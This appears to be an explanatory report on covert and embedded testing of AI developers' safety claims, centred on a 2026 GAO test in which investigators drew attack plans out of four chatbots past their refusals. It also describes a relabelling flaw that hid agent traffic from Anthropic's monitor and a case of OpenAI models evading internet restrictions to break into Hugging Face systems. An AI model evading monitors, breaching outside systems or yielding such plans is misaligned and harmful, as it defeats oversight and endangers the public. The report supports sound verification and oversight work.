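# Covert testing as a way to verify AI developers' safety practices

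## What covert testing is and how AI safety claims are checked now

In a covert test, the tester hides their identity or purpose so that the organisation treats them like any other customer, user or intruder. Public bodies have sent covert testers to airports, banks and shops for decades. In 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit and investigation body of Congress, tried the method on four AI chatbots. It is unclear whether covert tests could also check what the companies that build the most capable AI systems tell the public about safety. Regulators now get most of their safety information from the companies themselves or from assessors the companies have let in.

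Mystery shopping is an everyday example of covert testing. Suppose a restaurant chain wants to know whether its branches ask young-looking customers for proof of age before serving them alcohol. Head office could have each manager fill in a form, announce an audit for next Tuesday, send an unannounced inspector with a badge, or station someone in each branch for three months. It could also pay a young-looking 22-year-old to order a beer. Only the 22-year-old would find out how a waiter treats an ordinary customer, because the waiter would believe she was one.

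All of these have counterparts in AI. The manager's form corresponds to a self-report, a developer's own account of its safeguards. (A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harm, such as a refusal, a content filter, an account suspension or an access control.) The usual self-report is the system card, which a company publishes with a new model to describe how it tested the model and what it found. The person with the desk corresponds to an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who has staff-like access with the developer's knowledge and under agreed terms. The inspector with the badge corresponds to an unannounced inspection, which people easily confuse with a covert test. An inspector surprises the staff once, and after that they know they are being watched. A covert tester using a persona, an invented identity with its own account and history, can go on for weeks without anybody changing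 their behaviour.

A covert test checks only the people who don't know about it. The restaurant's head office knows about the shopper, but the branch does not. A developer can test its own engineers in the same way by hiring a red team, a group that attacks a system with permission to find its weaknesses, without telling the engineers on duty. This does not test the management, which chose the red team and will read the results first. A regulator who doubts the management needs a tester whom nobody at the company knows about.

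### Three claims, seen from outside

Three of the many safety claims developers make are concrete enough to test: that models refuse dangerous requests, that the model weights are hard to steal, and that the published evaluations are honest and describe the product people use.

Refusals are the easiest safeguard to see. Anyone can open an account, ask for something the model should not provide and read the answer. The tester can also see whether the company suspends the account, but not whether an internal alert went off and someone ignored it. Testers also see only the safeguards that apply to accounts like theirs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that a covert tester with an ordinary subscription would probably never have found. The public learned of it because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed it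 in its own risk report.

Outsiders can see very little of how a company secures its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Outsiders can read the company's security promises and the incidents it admits to. They can also look at its internet-facing machines, though probing those without permission raises legal problems. They can't see how the company stores the weights, who has access to them, or whether anyone would notice them being copied.

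Outsiders can partly check the third claim, evaluation integrity, by rerunning a public benchmark on the public product and comparing the score with the published one. This catches obvious mismatches, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. A developer that knows an account belongs to an evaluator could also serve it a different system, so a good score from that account is weaker evidence about what everyone else gets.

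### Who checks, and on whose terms

With a system card, the developer decides what to test, when to publish and what to leave out. It needs no advance notice or right to redact, because it controls the testing and writes the text. Outside evaluators also appear in system cards, but at the developer's invitation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes "inviting external experts" to test its models. In its answers for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI wrote that it reports such assessors' findings in system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is possible and what is relevant.

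An outside review of a self-report is a stronger check than the self-report alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In a 2025 review, METR listed the non-public evidence behind its conclusions: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had a version of the report with five passages that the public one lacked, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Because all of this private evidence came from Anthropic, reviewers are much better able to catch a weak argument than a false statement.

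Embedding is the attempt to get past this. In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws. The monitor covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and hid it from the monitor. METR judged some of the vulnerabilities "highly non-obvious" to anyone without technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a mystery shopper would not have found them.

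On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a standing arrangement that gives a METR team employee-like access. The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety but can let outsiders see it and report their conclusions. An article in the Ukrainian press, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), set out the terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it finds a redaction justified. Everyone at Anthropic can know who the six researchers are, so the company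 has notice that it is being checked.

Redaction has mattered a good deal in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the announcement, came out under a wider rule that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could state its overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this would keep confidential information from speeding up rival developers. That may well be a good reason, but readers have to trust that the removed evidence supports METR's conclusions. Redaction had caused fewer problems in the spring, when METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reported that, apart from cases flagged in the text, no redactions had affected anything important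 to its conclusions.

An invited assessor can still contradict a developer in public, at least when the stakes are modest and the developer has agreed to it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

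OpenAI's version is more restrictive. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and selected internal evaluations, and calls this "not comparable" to employee-level access. OpenAI approves each Transluce employee beforehand and decides whether to grant requests for further access. It may also request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce does keep editorial control, and it takes no payment. It will report which requests OpenAI turned down and send the unredacted findings to a safety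 committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work in public as an essential part of the deal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Apollo's terms, which include one such limit. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it, such as that a safeguard is broken, unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

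NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) collected complaints about the programme. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where they could see what employees say to one another. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people who are not on the pre-approved list. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the field closely, is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI into it, but says flatly that it does not meet Altman's promise, and both judgments seem about right.

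Both companies also point to a wider pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), describes it as a set of voluntary commitments, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, that include working with independent external auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for minimum standards for internal controls. A company that hires its own auditor knows when the auditor is coming. Unless the standards cover redaction, it will presumably depend on the contract, as it does in the pilots.

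State law has gone a little further. According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year, though the developers still hire the auditor themselves.

### What the auditing proposals say about surprise

Two papers from 2026 propose better ways to check safety claims, and neither puts much weight on the auditor being unknown to the developer. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. They grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. Level 1 was the best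 existing practice in January 2026, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. Level 2, the near-term goal for the most advanced companies, gives auditors more non-public information, relies less on company statements, and covers the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

The top level bears most directly on covert testing, because there the auditor can rule out "materially significant deception by the auditee". This implies that audits feasible in January 2026 could not rule it out. Brundage and colleagues want to close that gap with deeper access and better technology. Their auditors are open about who they are and give companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors. A persona could fit easily into one part of the scheme, the continuous automated monitoring of fast-changing things such as the behaviour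 of a company's API, the interface through which outside software uses a model. An auditor who monitored the API from an account in the auditor's own name would see how the company serves its auditor, which may differ from how it serves other customers.

Charnock and colleagues argue for evaluating AI inside the companies that develop it. They say most third-party evaluations have tested models through external interfaces before release, while many of the risks now depend on how developers use AI internally. Their main example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models, during internal testing, got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught the incident, because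 the problem arose much earlier in development. This objection applies to covert testing through the public product as much as to ordinary testing, because a tester posing as a paying subscriber can reach only the finished model.

Charnock and colleagues include randomised spot checks among the possible timings for an assessment. The developer knows that a review will come within an agreed period, but not on which day. They cite nuclear safeguards, drug manufacturing and food hygiene as fields that already work like this. Surprise gives more confidence that the evaluator is seeing normal conditions, and the prospect of a visit may keep standards up between reviews. Other industries have evidence on how much difference surprise makes. But developers may need time to vet people, prepare devices and arrange supervision, a visit could interrupt a large training run, and companies may decline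 to volunteer. Surprise also adds little when checking things that are hard to fake for a visit. Charnock and colleagues favour a continuous presence, with time-limited reviews of any kind as a stopgap.

These are unannounced inspections, but the spot-checkers identify themselves as inspectors. Most of the practical objections are about getting them inside the company, which a tester who uses the public product does not need to do. The paper discusses deceiving the model rather than the developer. Evaluators could plant false beliefs in the model and watch what it does.

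The paper acknowledges that when evaluators are continuously present, staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels the evaluators cannot see. Another weakness comes from how the paper suggests handling false alarms, which attacks on live monitors can set off. It proposes that developers could tag the evaluators' traffic and filter out the resulting alerts. This is sensible for testing whether the monitor detects an attack, but it prevents evaluators from testing whether anyone at the company responds to the alert.

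None of the four pilots, as announced, is about protecting model weights from theft. Charnock and colleagues mention weight security as a future use of embedded assessment, and OpenAI says its first assessments concentrate on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use.

### How many tests are enough

Whoever runs the covert tests counts the attempts and the failures. The failure rate is the share of tests in which the safeguard did not stop the tester.

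Suppose a safeguard fails with probability *p* each time somebody tests it. It holds in one test with probability 1 − *p*, and if the tests are independent it holds in all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the tester sees at least one failure is whatever remains:

chance of finding a failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a safeguard lets through 5% of the requests it should block, a tester who tries twenty times has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of seeing at least one failure, and roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing none. A 95% chance of seeing at least one takes 59 tests, and the number needed rises quickly for rarer failures.

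| True failure rate | Chance that 20 tests find a failure | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

A tester who has run *n* tests and seen no failures can calculate how high the safeguard's failure rate could still be. The usual convention is to take the largest failure rate *p* that would produce no failures 5% of the time, which means solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The upper limit is about 15% after 20 tests without a failure (the exact figure is 14%) and 1% after 300.

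Small samples are also imprecise when they include failures. Three failures in ten tests suggest a failure rate of 30%, but the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. A few tests can still refute an absolute claim. If a company says its model never helps with a certain kind of request, one failure disproves the claim, even though no number of passes could have proved it.

The same formula applies to an attacker, who can also try repeatedly. If a safeguard fails 1% of the time, someone who makes a hundred independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, unless the company notices the pattern and closes the account. A covert test should therefore record what happens to the persona as well as what the model answers.

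The main weakness of these calculations is that they assume the attempts are independent. Suppose a filter always fails against one type of persona in twenty and never against the others. Twenty testers with randomly drawn personas have the 64% chance of seeing at least one failure given in the table. One tester who picks a single persona and sends twenty requests from it has a 5% chance, the same as with one request. Real safeguards probably fall somewhere between this case and full independence, and nobody outside the company knows where. A tester with money for sixty attempts is usually better off varying the persona and the wording than repeating one script. Even then, the failure rate describes only the requests that this tester thought of, and a determined attacker has no reason to stick to those.

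## The 2026 GAO test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok

In spring 2026, GAO investigators opened accounts on four AI chatbots, posed as members of the public and tried to get help planning attacks. All four chatbots refused at first but produced plans within hours. The full account is in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), report number GAO-27-108814, which the agency dated 16 October and released on 18 November.

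Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire and the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, requested the work. GAO examined how someone could use commercially available AI to harm national security or the economy. It did not try to measure how often safeguards fail or determine which company has the best ones. Most objections to the test are about interpreting it as if it had.

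### How GAO ran the test

The audit lasted from December 2025 to October 2026, though testing each platform took only hours. GAO first talked to experts, then settled on two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.

GAO then picked the four most used platforms as of April 2026: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), the usage figures came from a survey and US web traffic data. Markus Brinsa, who runs the company SEIKOURI and writes about chatbots that misbehave, covers the method in more detail than most of the news coverage does.

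GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and published the results under randomly assigned letters, A to D. Random assignment kept GAO from giving a platform the scenario it was most likely to fail, but it can't do much more than that with four tests. If platform A had passed and platform C had failed, nobody could have told whether A was safer, had an easier scenario or was lucky.

The investigators signed up as individual subscribers, posing as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They started on free accounts and later bought paid subscriptions, which allow heavier use, for Claude, Gemini and Grok. Brinsa mentions no paid plan for ChatGPT.

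Secrecy probably affected how the companies treated the accounts more than how the chatbots answered. A chatbot usually has no information about who holds an account, so a GAO employee using her own name might well have obtained the same plans. But a company that noticed the name could have watched the account more closely or deliberately left it alone. Because GAO used personas, the enforcement it saw was presumably what any customer would get.

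The investigators began with prepared prompts from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (the US government's standards body), the nonprofit research organisation MITRE and academic studies. According to Brinsa, these prompts failed on all four platforms. The investigators then improvised, writing each new prompt in response to the chatbot's last answer, and this worked on all four. GAO describes the techniques only as "common" and did not publish them.

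If GAO had used only its scripted prompts, it would have reported that all four chatbots passed. Developers can read the same published studies as GAO, and they have good reason to train their models against the examples. A covert tester who wants to learn something new therefore has to keep the prompts secret, as well as the tester's identity. But when the tester improvises, the result depends on who is doing it. Another investigator might have needed three hours, or thirty, or given up. GAO acknowledges that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

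This also limits what the personas can show about beginners. GAO worries that AI gives less-skilled people expertise they would otherwise lack. The accounts appeared to belong to such people, but the investigator using them knew some ways around safeguards. GAO would have needed to test with actual beginners to find out what they can do.

GAO decided in advance that an investigator would end a test once the platform had produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. It ran one test per platform, and each lasted less than 12 hours. According to GAO's report, the tests took place in spring. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) dates them to April, while Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), which relays reporting by the cable channel MS NOW, dates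 them to May.

### Checking whether the plans would work

Chatbots can produce plans that sound convincing but are nonsense, so GAO had to find out whether the plans it received were any good. It first worked out with experts which parts it could check safely. Its investigators consulted the commander of a big-city fire department's bomb squad and a director of operational continuity at an association of electric companies. They also visited suggested locations, found and photographed suggested materials, and checked whether buying the materials would trigger any reporting requirement.

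GAO did not build or attack anything, and it says that for reasons of safety and time it could not verify every step. It called information viable if someone who planned an attack with it could probably carry the plan out. This is a fairly modest standard, since, as Brinsa notes, an attack's success would still depend on the traffic, the weather and the police.

The site visits turned up mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026), an Associated Press report, mentions one case in which the roads were in the wrong place and another in which high walls would have made the targets hard to see. GAO still judged the information from all four platforms sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. That judgment seems reasonable for errors that anyone would notice on arriving at the site, but less clearly so for errors in the steps GAO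 could not check, because nobody knows how many such errors there were.

The plans also differed in how specific they were. Two included an exact date and time, while another included only a season.

### What the safeguards did

Every platform's safeguards responded in some way, by refusing a request, removing information or suspending the account. The investigators got past them every time.

One company suspended the covert account after testing had ended. According to Brinsa, two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, although Raw Story mentions only one such deletion. GAO could not tell whether safeguards or errors caused the deletions.

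An outside tester often can't tell whether a safeguard removed a dangerous conversation or a bug lost it, because both look the same from a customer's account. An embedded assessor with access to the company's logs could probably find out which happened in minutes. The two methods would work well together here if the covert tester handed over the account details after the test.

A suspension the day after doesn't take back a plan that the user has already copied, but it may still be useful. Carrying out an attack takes longer than planning one, so a company that spots the conversation a day later could still call the police. GAO's test was poorly suited to measuring this because the investigators stopped once they had the information. A real attacker might have come back with more questions, giving the company more chances to notice.

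News outlets have disagreed somewhat over whether to say that the safeguards failed. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), an automated comparison of eleven outlets' coverage, traces the disagreement to GAO. According to GAO's written report, the safeguards triggered and the investigators then circumvented them. But Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, said that in "our single test of each of these companies" the safeguards "failed".

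Both descriptions are accurate, but Walsh's is more useful for counting failures. The safeguards did not stop the tester in any of the four tests, so the failure rate is four out of four. A refusal that the user gets around a few hours later still delays that user. The delay may have some value, and a company could fairly ask for credit for it, but the company would have to show how long the delay was.

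### The companies' replies

All four companies wrote to GAO, which printed their letters as appendices. Anthropic's takes up six pages and SpaceXAI's one.

Anthropic did not dispute that a persistent tester who lies about their reasons can get harmful content from an AI system. "We take the finding seriously," the company wrote, but it said it could not verify GAO's findings. Covert testing makes this complaint likely, because a company that does not know which account the tester used cannot look up the conversation. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. OpenAI evidently received or found enough information to review ChatGPT's answers one by one.

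Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models and said it continues to improve them. Nearly every public test of a chatbot will also cover earlier models. About six months passed between the testing and the report's release, and any of these companies could have replaced its main model in that time. But a newer model isn't necessarily harder to fool, so Google's reply is a better reason to repeat the test than to ignore the result.

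SpaceXAI wrote that it "continues to work diligently" on safety with each release. It also noted that GAO had used a paid account in the United States, which it said has a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules. This narrows the finding, because the safeguards on free accounts or accounts in other countries may be stricter. It is not very reassuring, though, since somebody planning an attack in the United States could easily have a paid account there, and if a subscription loosens the safeguards, an attacker can buy one cheaply.

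In its reply, OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond to the findings and the remaining work. It also gave a count of ChatGPT's bad answers.

According to Raw Story, the companies also said they had strengthened their safeguards since the test, and they objected that GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have found the same material.

GAO accepted that the companies were working on the problem but did not think this changed the conclusion. Walsh told reporters that the companies had assured GAO that the problem was "an area of concern and ongoing research". He said the technology in its current state can still be dangerous and that its misuse is a growing risk to the country.

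### Three bad answers out of 325

According to Brinsa's account of OpenAI's letter, the company reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy expectations. GAO reviewed what was presumably the same exchange and recorded that ChatGPT had given its investigator a viable attack plan.

Both can be right, because they are counting different things. OpenAI graded responses, and GAO graded whole conversations. If each response fails with probability 3/325, independently of the others, the formula for repeated tests gives the chance of at least one failure in a conversation of 325 responses:

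1 − (1 − 3/325)³²⁵ ≈ 95%

A model that gets 99 answers in 100 right would give at least one wrong answer in 19 out of 20 conversations of this length. The risk is lower in shorter conversations, but it rises quickly with length.

| Responses in the conversation | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9% |
| 50 | 37% |
| 100 | 60% |
| 325 | 95% |

For no more than one in twenty of these long conversations to contain a failure, a company would need a failure rate of about 0.016% per response, or roughly one in 6,300, which is nearly sixty times lower than OpenAI's.

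The independence assumption is certainly wrong here, which makes the per-response rate even less informative. GAO's investigators adapted each prompt to the previous answer, so one success would have made the next more likely, and bad answers would have bunched together. If 100 conversations of 325 responses each contained 300 bad answers in total, the per-response rate would again be 0.9%. The conversation-level failure rate would be 100% if the bad answers were spread evenly, with three in each conversation, but 1% if they all fell in a single conversation. A regulator who receives only the per-response rate therefore can't work out how often a persistent user succeeds.

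The rate is also easy to dilute. If the investigator had asked ChatGPT for a thousand recipes as well, the rate would have dropped from 0.9% to about 0.2% without making anyone safer. The prepared prompts had a similar but smaller effect if OpenAI's 325 responses included them, because every refusal they produced would count as a pass.

Grading one response at a time can also miss harm that no single response contains. GAO was concerned that the platforms pulled existing information together into a plan. An answer about one step may be harmless and comply with every policy, but fifty such answers in the right order can form a harmful plan that violates policy. In principle, a conversation could fail GAO's test without any substandard responses. OpenAI found three, but its count doesn't show whether the plan depended on those three or on the other 322.

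The response-level count still helps engineers find the particular answers that went wrong, and a company can compute it automatically over millions of chats. But it doesn't answer GAO's question, and neither does a system card that reports only per-response refusal rates.

### How far four out of four goes

Four failures in four tests give a rather weak estimate of the failure rate. The standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 100%. The lower end is the rate at which four failures in a row would occur 2.5% of the time (*p*⁴ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.40). Even on favourable assumptions, then, the result is compatible with safeguards that stop this kind of tester more than half the time.

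The interval assumes the four platforms are a random sample from a larger group, but GAO chose them because they were the most used. That choice works well for studying the products most Americans use, but nobody can extend the result to smaller chatbots, whose safeguards may be better or much worse. The Stochastic Parrot notes that GAO describes the sample as not statistically significant.

The four tests were also not independent of one another. GAO designed them all, using the same kind of persona and the same source of prepared prompts, so if its investigators were unusually good at this, that would have made failure more likely in every test. For any single company, the evidence is one failure in one test, and the same calculation gives a failure rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. A customer can therefore learn almost nothing from the test about how often Gemini or Claude gives in to a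 persistent user.

Each test was a campaign of up to 24 working hours by a person who kept trying. A 40% failure rate for such campaigns is compatible with a tiny failure rate for single requests, as OpenAI's count illustrates. Quoting GAO's result as "chatbots help terrorists 100% of the time" confuses the two rates.

The result is much stronger as evidence about what can happen. GAO found a failure on every platform it tried, which shows that these safeguards can fail. No company claimed otherwise in its reply, and Anthropic conceded the point. A more realistic claim is that the safeguards make misuse slow, difficult and likely to get noticed. GAO's time limit is directly relevant to that claim. Its investigators got past the safeguards of four leading products in under 12 hours each, using common techniques and subscriptions that anyone can buy. A company that believes its safeguards impose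 a serious delay now has a specific figure to dispute. For checking safety claims, that figure is probably the most valuable finding in the report, more so than the fact that all four products failed.

### The missing search engine

The companies make a good objection about the control group, but it applies to only one of the two conclusions people draw from the test.

GAO agrees that the information was not new, but argues on the web page for *Artificial Intelligence* that the platforms added speed, because they could turn the information into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The test supports only the first half of that comparison, because GAO had nobody attempt the same task with a search engine and a library, which might have taken two months or only a weekend.

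The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, ran into the same difficulty. In its paper *An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning*, three platforms gave detailed information on every topic tested, but the organisation said traditional research would likely have turned up the same material. Both groups of testers got this kind of information from chatbots, but neither result establishes how much the chatbots helped.

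Measuring how much the chatbots helped would require a comparison. GAO could recruit people of similar ability, give half a chatbot and half only a search engine, and set both groups the same scenario and 24-hour limit. Experts would then rate the plans without knowing which tool each person had used. Researchers call the difference between the two groups uplift. GAO may have had good reasons not to do this, since it would mean paying participants to plan bombings and then keeping the plans secure. Without this comparison, the test can't show how much more dangerous AI has made the world.

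Checking a company's claim that its model refuses dangerous requests requires no control group. If a company tells the public that its chatbot won't help build a bomb, and the chatbot does, the company's statement is wrong regardless of what is on the internet. Covert testing is well suited to checking this claim, and the GAO result holds up on this point. The companies' objection is an answer to Senator Hassan's warnings about public safety, but it does little to defend their descriptions of their own products.

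According to ABC News, the authorities say that gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada. These cases show that people with violent intentions do turn to chatbots, but they don't settle the question of uplift, because we don't know whether the gunmen would have managed without one.

### Why GAO did not name the platforms

GAO reported that platform B produced one kind of plan and platform D another, but did not disclose which company each letter stood for. It also redacted details of the plans and information about the models, and withheld the techniques its investigators used. Its stated reason was to avoid helping attackers.

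There is a strong case for withholding the techniques and the details of the plans, because a public report that explained how to get a bomb plan out of a popular chatbot would be worse than the problem it described. There is also a decent case for withholding the platforms' names. Naming the platform that gave the most complete plan would send attackers to it. It could also mislead other readers, because each platform was tested only once, two on one scenario and two on another. Newspapers would still have ranked the companies, and the ranking would have reflected mostly chance.

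The platforms' anonymity mattered less than it might have, because a federal investigator got past the safeguards of all four. If two had passed, every company could have hinted that its own platform was one of them.

The report identifies the four platforms only by letter, so the public cannot tell which results belong to which company. The company that suspended the covert account gets no credit for it, and nobody can ask why at least one of the others did not. A business choosing between the four cannot use the report to compare them. If a company promises improvements in general terms, outsiders cannot check whether it fixed the particular problem GAO found.

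Software security has a partial solution. People who discover a flaw usually tell the company privately, then publish once it has had time to make a repair or a deadline has passed. GAO has already shared findings privately with companies that asked. It could publish the names after a second round of tests, when the original weaknesses should be less useful to an attacker. The names would also be more informative if GAO tested each platform several times.

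### Hearings and the case for a retest

Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee in the Congress that begins in January 2027. On a call with reporters the day before the report came out, she said one of her first hearings will cover AI risks and ways to improve safety. "We need to act now," she said, adding that if Congress does nothing, a bad actor will eventually use AI to carry out a major attack. Her forecast goes well beyond the test, which did not measure how likely anyone is to attempt an attack.

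According to Raw Story, she wants legislation that would bar companies from releasing a model until its safeguards are adequate, require them to tell the police about illegal activity, and create a continuing process to keep the protections current. GAO's findings are most helpful for the reporting requirement, since the one confirmed suspension came after the user already had the plan. They are least helpful for deciding what "adequate" means, because all four leading products failed the test. Requiring a pass would have kept them all off the market in the spring, while a standard low enough to accept their performance would have required nothing of the companies.

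The companies say they have improved their safeguards since then. Brinsa replies that "promises are not reruns", and he is right that only another test could show whether they have. GAO plans a second AI review, requested by Representative August Pfluger. MeriTalk describes it as a review of how terrorists use AI and how federal agencies respond, so it would not repeat the chatbot test. When MeriTalk reported on it, GAO had accepted the request and was waiting for staff to become available.

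A proper rerun, with ten tests on each of the four platforms at the full 24 working hours each, would take only 960 hours, or about 24 weeks of work for one investigator, plus the time of the experts who check the results. If a platform failed all ten tests, the lower end of the confidence interval for its failure rate would rise from 2.5% to 69%. If some tests ran out of time, GAO would have its first evidence that the safeguards can hold. The rerun would need new personas and several investigators. GAO should also record how long each test takes, because a count of failures would not show that a platform had improved if it still failed but took 20 hours instead of 10.

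## Earlier covert tests of US agencies and programmes

Nobody has yet repeated GAO's chatbot test, but federal investigators have repeated several older covert tests, on nuclear regulators, a health insurance marketplace, building guards and airport screeners. Each organisation knew it had failed before it was retested, but most failed again. Some of the reasons would also apply to AI companies.

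### How GAO plans a covert test

In 2007, a House committee asked how GAO did its undercover work. Gregory Kutz, who ran that work, described in *Investigative Operations* a procedure that starts with a written request from Congress (Kutz, 2007). Most GAO work starts this way. In Statecraft's *How to Investigate the Federal Government*, GAO's head of congressional relations says the agency starts about 5 or 6% of its work on its own initiative.

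GAO first considers whether it has the authority to run the test, whether the agency's inspector general should do it instead, and whether anybody could get hurt. The investigators then pick the parts of the programme that look most vulnerable and write a plan covering the legal issues and each step of the operation. In 2007 an assistant director, Kutz and two of GAO's top managers had to approve it.

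The agency under test gets no notice. Kutz calls this a "red team" operation, although a red team at an AI company normally has the company's permission. GAO's computer specialists, by contrast, told agencies before testing their systems, so even GAO did not treat surprise as essential for every kind of security test.

The investigators make birth certificates, driving licences, credit cards and utility bills for their personas, using equipment and materials that anyone can buy. They rely on public information and don't consult insiders, so a successful test shows what a criminal of moderate means could do, and nobody inside the agency knows enough to leak the plan. But the test can't show what a dishonest employee could do, which is the bigger worry for some safeguards.

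Before the real attempt, investigators often make a dry run to see whether security has changed since they wrote the plan. In tests away from GAO's headquarters, a second team watches from nearby. If someone realizes the persona is fake, the second team identifies everyone as GAO investigators and alerts the police. If the investigators find a serious and immediate danger to the public, they stop and tell law enforcement at once.

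After a test, GAO briefs the member of Congress who asked for it, then holds what it calls a "corrective action briefing" with the agency. At this briefing, officials learn that GAO has tested them, what it found and how they might fix the problems. GAO then publishes a report, which usually leaves out the invented names. If the findings touch on national security, the agency can check the draft for sensitive information before publication.

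### Buying radioactive material

GAO's longest series of covert tests concerns the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the use of radioactive materials in hospitals, factories and construction. Most states, known as agreement states, have agreed with the NRC to issue these licences themselves. The fear is that a terrorist could pose as a business, buy some of the material and build a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter it. Regulators sort quantities of material into five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. Category 3 starts at the minimum amount that could cause permanent injury, and category 2 starts at ten times that.

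*Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) describes how GAO investigators invented two companies and applied for a licence for each, one from the NRC and the other from an agreement state. An NRC examiner telephoned with corrections and asked the company to certify that its machines would return to the office between jobs. The company had no office, but the investigators faxed the certification, and the licence arrived about four weeks after they had applied. The state's examiner said she would visit before approving anything, so GAO withdrew that application.

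The investigators then altered the NRC licence to remove its quantity limit and faxed it to two suppliers. Both offered to sell, and one proposed twice as many machines as GAO had asked for, with a volume discount. GAO did not buy any machines.

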